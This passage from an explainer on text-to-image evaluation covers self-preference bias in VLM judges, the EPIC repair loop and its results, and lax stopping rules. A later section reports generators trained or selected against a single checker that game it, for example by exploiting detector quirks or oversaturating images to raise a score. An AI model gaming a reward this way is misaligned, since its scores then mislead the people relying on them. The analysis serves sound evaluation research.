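Judges tend to favour their own text output. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had twelve VLMs caption 4,500 photographs and score one another's captions. They adjusted the scores for how generous each judge was and how highly the twelve judges rated each model's captions. All twelve models still favoured their own captions, and LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions from other LLaVA models. Combining several judges reduced the bias.

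*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark for language models, reports a modest effect of the same kind. Models acting as judges were less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's answers were.

Koyama and colleagues suggest that a model gives high scores to text it would have been likely to write itself. This explanation doesn't directly apply to a VLM that looks at a picture from another network, even if the same company made both. Published measurements of family bias for generated pictures are hard to find. The results from Li and colleagues don't isolate it, but the Gemma judges also shrank the gap between the generators, so a preference for Qwen pictures can't be the main explanation for the smaller gap. A proper test would have judges from several families assess pictures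 from each family's generator, with human labels for every picture. Until such a test is done, using a judge from a different family than the generator is a sensible precaution.

### How EPIC repairs a picture

A program can use a failed check to decide what to change, rather than starting again after each failure. EPIC (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) does this without training any of the models it uses.

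EPIC uses the VLM Qwen3-VL-32B to turn the original prompt into a list of requirements, such as objects, counts, attributes and relations. A program checks the list for mistakes, such as a relation to an object that isn't listed, and sends the list back to the VLM for review if it finds one. The list then stays the same for every picture. RAISE, an earlier repair method, revises its list as it goes, so a mistake about one picture can change the requirements for the next. EPIC also has the VLM write up to eight versions of the prompt for the generator.

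For each picture, EPIC marks every requirement as satisfied, uncertain or violated:

- For counts, SAM 3 finds the objects at two confidence levels. If both counts are seven, the requirement is satisfied. If one is six and the other eight, it is uncertain.
- For attributes, a model similar to CLIP compares a close-up of each object with a description. With seven brass keys, the lowest score decides.
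- For relations, a program uses the outlines of the objects and, where necessary, their estimated depth.

EPIC edits or regenerates a picture depending on what is wrong with it. Suppose the prompt asks for seven keys, a map and a table. If SAM 3 finds the map, the table and only six keys, EPIC uses an editing model to add a key. If there are eight keys, it uses the model to remove one. If there are nine keys or no map, EPIC generates a new picture. It usually does the same when the relations between objects are wrong, because they involve the whole layout.

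EPIC stops when it has marked every requirement as satisfied. The VLM can overrule some checks that keep failing, such as those for colour or material, but never a count check. After 32 generations or edits, EPIC returns the best picture so far and records that it ran out of attempts. It ranks the pictures by the number of satisfied counts and considers the overall scene and style last, so a photograph with seven keys could rank above a linocut with six.

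### What EPIC gains

The table gives GenEval 2 scores for the generator FLUX.2 [klein] 9B alone and with the two repair methods. The last row is the geometric mean of Soft-TIFA.

| | One picture | RAISE | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.8 | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| Attributes | 88.9 | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| Counts | 57.6 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| Positions | 75.1 | 86.6 | 81.1 |
| Verbs | 37.6 | 46.4 | 41.6 |
| Geometric mean | 34.2 | 52.2 | 71.5 |

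EPIC's large lead over RAISE comes from counts, since RAISE scores higher on everything else. The improvement in counts is fairly convincing because SAM 3 guides the count repairs, while a VLM scores the results. Repair and scoring aren't completely separate, though. In a repeat with five seeds, EPIC scored 65.9 compared with 35.7 for a single picture, but Qwen3-VL-32B both took part in the repairs and gave the scores.

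EPIC averaged 13.6 generations or edits per prompt and took about 176 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for one picture. The score on an automatic measure of picture quality fell slightly, from 4.83 to 4.79 out of 5.

The benefit is less clear on prompts that don't come from templates. On DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, 25 volunteers compared EPIC's pictures with those from four other methods, including a single generation. There was no significant difference in how well the pictures matched the prompts. One likely reason is that EPIC's list of requirements was more often incomplete on DrawBench. According to GPT-5.6 Sol, the list was complete for only 73.5% of DrawBench's prompts, compared with 97.6% of GenEval 2's. EPIC tended to miss style, among other requirements, so someone who wants a linocut should check that the list includes it before EPIC starts.

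Mun and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol assess 1,000 of the checks without seeing EPIC's results. When EPIC marked a requirement as satisfied, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed 91.7% of the time. But EPIC marked only 61.8% of the requirements that GPT-5.6 Sol judged satisfied, so it probably makes many unnecessary repairs. When a VLM did all the checking instead, the average number of generations and edits fell to 5.75 and the score fell to 63.7, so the VLM probably accepted more wrong pictures.

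The original GenEval benchmark's detector rejected 227 of EPIC's pictures, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 (83.7%) met the requirements, including 35 of the 41 rejected for their counts. This fits the human audit of the benchmark. But GPT-5.5 makes mistakes too, and it assessed only rejected pictures, so the result doesn't show how many wrong pictures the detector accepts. If only a detector rejects the picture of the keys, it's worth checking that picture again before paying for another.

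### Repair loops with weaker stopping rules

A repair loop can undo the benefit of careful checks by averaging them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COMFYCLAW*, describe a language model that builds and revises the steps of an image-generation program. The same model checks each picture, and its score combines the share of requirements met with a mark for quality and overall match from 1 to 10:

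score = 0.6 × share of requirements met + 0.4 × mark / 10

An attractive picture with six keys scores .893 if it meets eight of nine requirements and gets a mark of 9. A plainer picture scores .88 if it meets all nine and gets a 7. The system returns the highest-scoring picture, so it would choose the one with six keys.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the controlling model, ComfyClaw raised the generator Z-Image-Turbo's score on the GenEval 2 benchmark from 41.9 to 62.0. With the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B, the score rose only from 32.8 to 36.2. The controlling model both makes and checks the repairs, so these figures don't show whether the smaller model is worse at making them or at checking them.

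A system can also stop too early. In Mun and colleagues' tests, T2I-Copilot often accepted its first picture as complete. It averaged 1.24 generations or edits per prompt and scored only 36.6 on GenEval 2.

*IMUG-Bench* (2026) describes a loop in which a model criticises and redraws its own picture. If no version is satisfactory within the limit, the loop returns the latest one, and the user needs to know that it failed.

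### Training or selecting against one checker

When developers train a generator to pass a check, the check can stop detecting the generator's errors, even if the generator improves. Suppose 4% of the generator's pictures are correct and the check has the same error rates as before. The check then passes 13.2% of all the pictures, and 27% of those are correct. If training makes the generator produce only the kinds of picture that used to pass, in the same proportions, its measured score rises from 13% to 100%, while its true success rate rises from 4% to 27%.

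Reward-trained models show milder versions of this. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Janus-Pro-1B, with rewards from different automatic scorers. With the detector Grounding DINO as the reward, the detector's score rose while separate scores for beauty and human preference fell. With a model of human preferences as the reward, the pictures became more colourful but matched their prompts less well. Combining the two rewards only partly helped.

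This is partly because the detector misses many of the flaws. Hong and colleagues tested it on 202 pairs of pictures, each with a clean picture and one with visible defects, such as distorted objects. It gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Even so, training with the detector raised the model's score for matching prompts on WISE, a separate benchmark, from .242 to .291, so some of the improvement was real.

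*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a more extreme case. A preference score kept rising during training, but from about step 160 the pictures became badly oversaturated.

Flow-GRPO, the clearest example for counting, used a detector check like GenEval's to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the model's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95. In an independent test, Zhao and colleagues counted objects by hand and found that a model trained this way was reliable up to four objects, the most that GenEval tests, but almost never right at seven.

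Zhang and Liu show that training can also adapt a generator to a detector's quirks. The original model drew "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector labelled a teddy bear and rejected. The toy remained when training included Flow-GRPO's usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the model always drew the kind of animal that the detector recognised as a bear, but all its pictures had the same pale background, which the reward didn't measure. A change like that could easily replace a requested style, such as linocut, without lowering the score.

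Choosing the best of many pictures with one check carries a similar risk, even though the generator doesn't change. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) tested selection from 195 pictures and warns that the search can exploit a checker's biases, improving one measure while worsening another. In Zhang and Liu's study, choosing from eight pictures made by the original model recovered 90% of the benchmark gain from training, excluding relative position.

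Someone who uses a check to steer repairs or choose among many pictures should leave the final decision to a different check or a person. They should also measure the false-accept rate again on the repaired or chosen pictures, because these are not typical of the generator's output.

### Placing the objects by program

A program can avoid most counting errors by placing the objects itself. Zhao and colleagues made their training pictures this way. FLUX.1-dev drew single objects on plain backgrounds, another model cut them out, and a program pasted the required number of copies onto a grey canvas. To get seven brass keys, a user could generate one key, a folded map and a green table in the linocut style, then have a program paste seven copies of the key where they don't overlap. Using several versions of the key would keep the copies from all being identical.

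Pasted objects don't cast shadows on one another, and their lighting and perspective may not match. These flaws would be obvious in a photograph but matter less in a linocut, which often has no shadows. The linocut's gouge marks could still stop abruptly around each pasted key. Pictures drawn entirely by code also involve a trade-off between accuracy and appearance.

Having a generator redraw the pasted picture can make it look more natural, but can also change the count. The planted grids, which leave most of the drawing to the generator, had the right number in only 59% of pictures. Zhao and colleagues instead put the layout into the starting noise. In realistic scenes with five objects, this raised the exact-match rate from 56.7% to 72.6%, but more than a quarter of those pictures were still wrong. A user who needs exactly seven keys can paste them in as the last step. The program then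 guarantees the count, but the other atoms still need checking.
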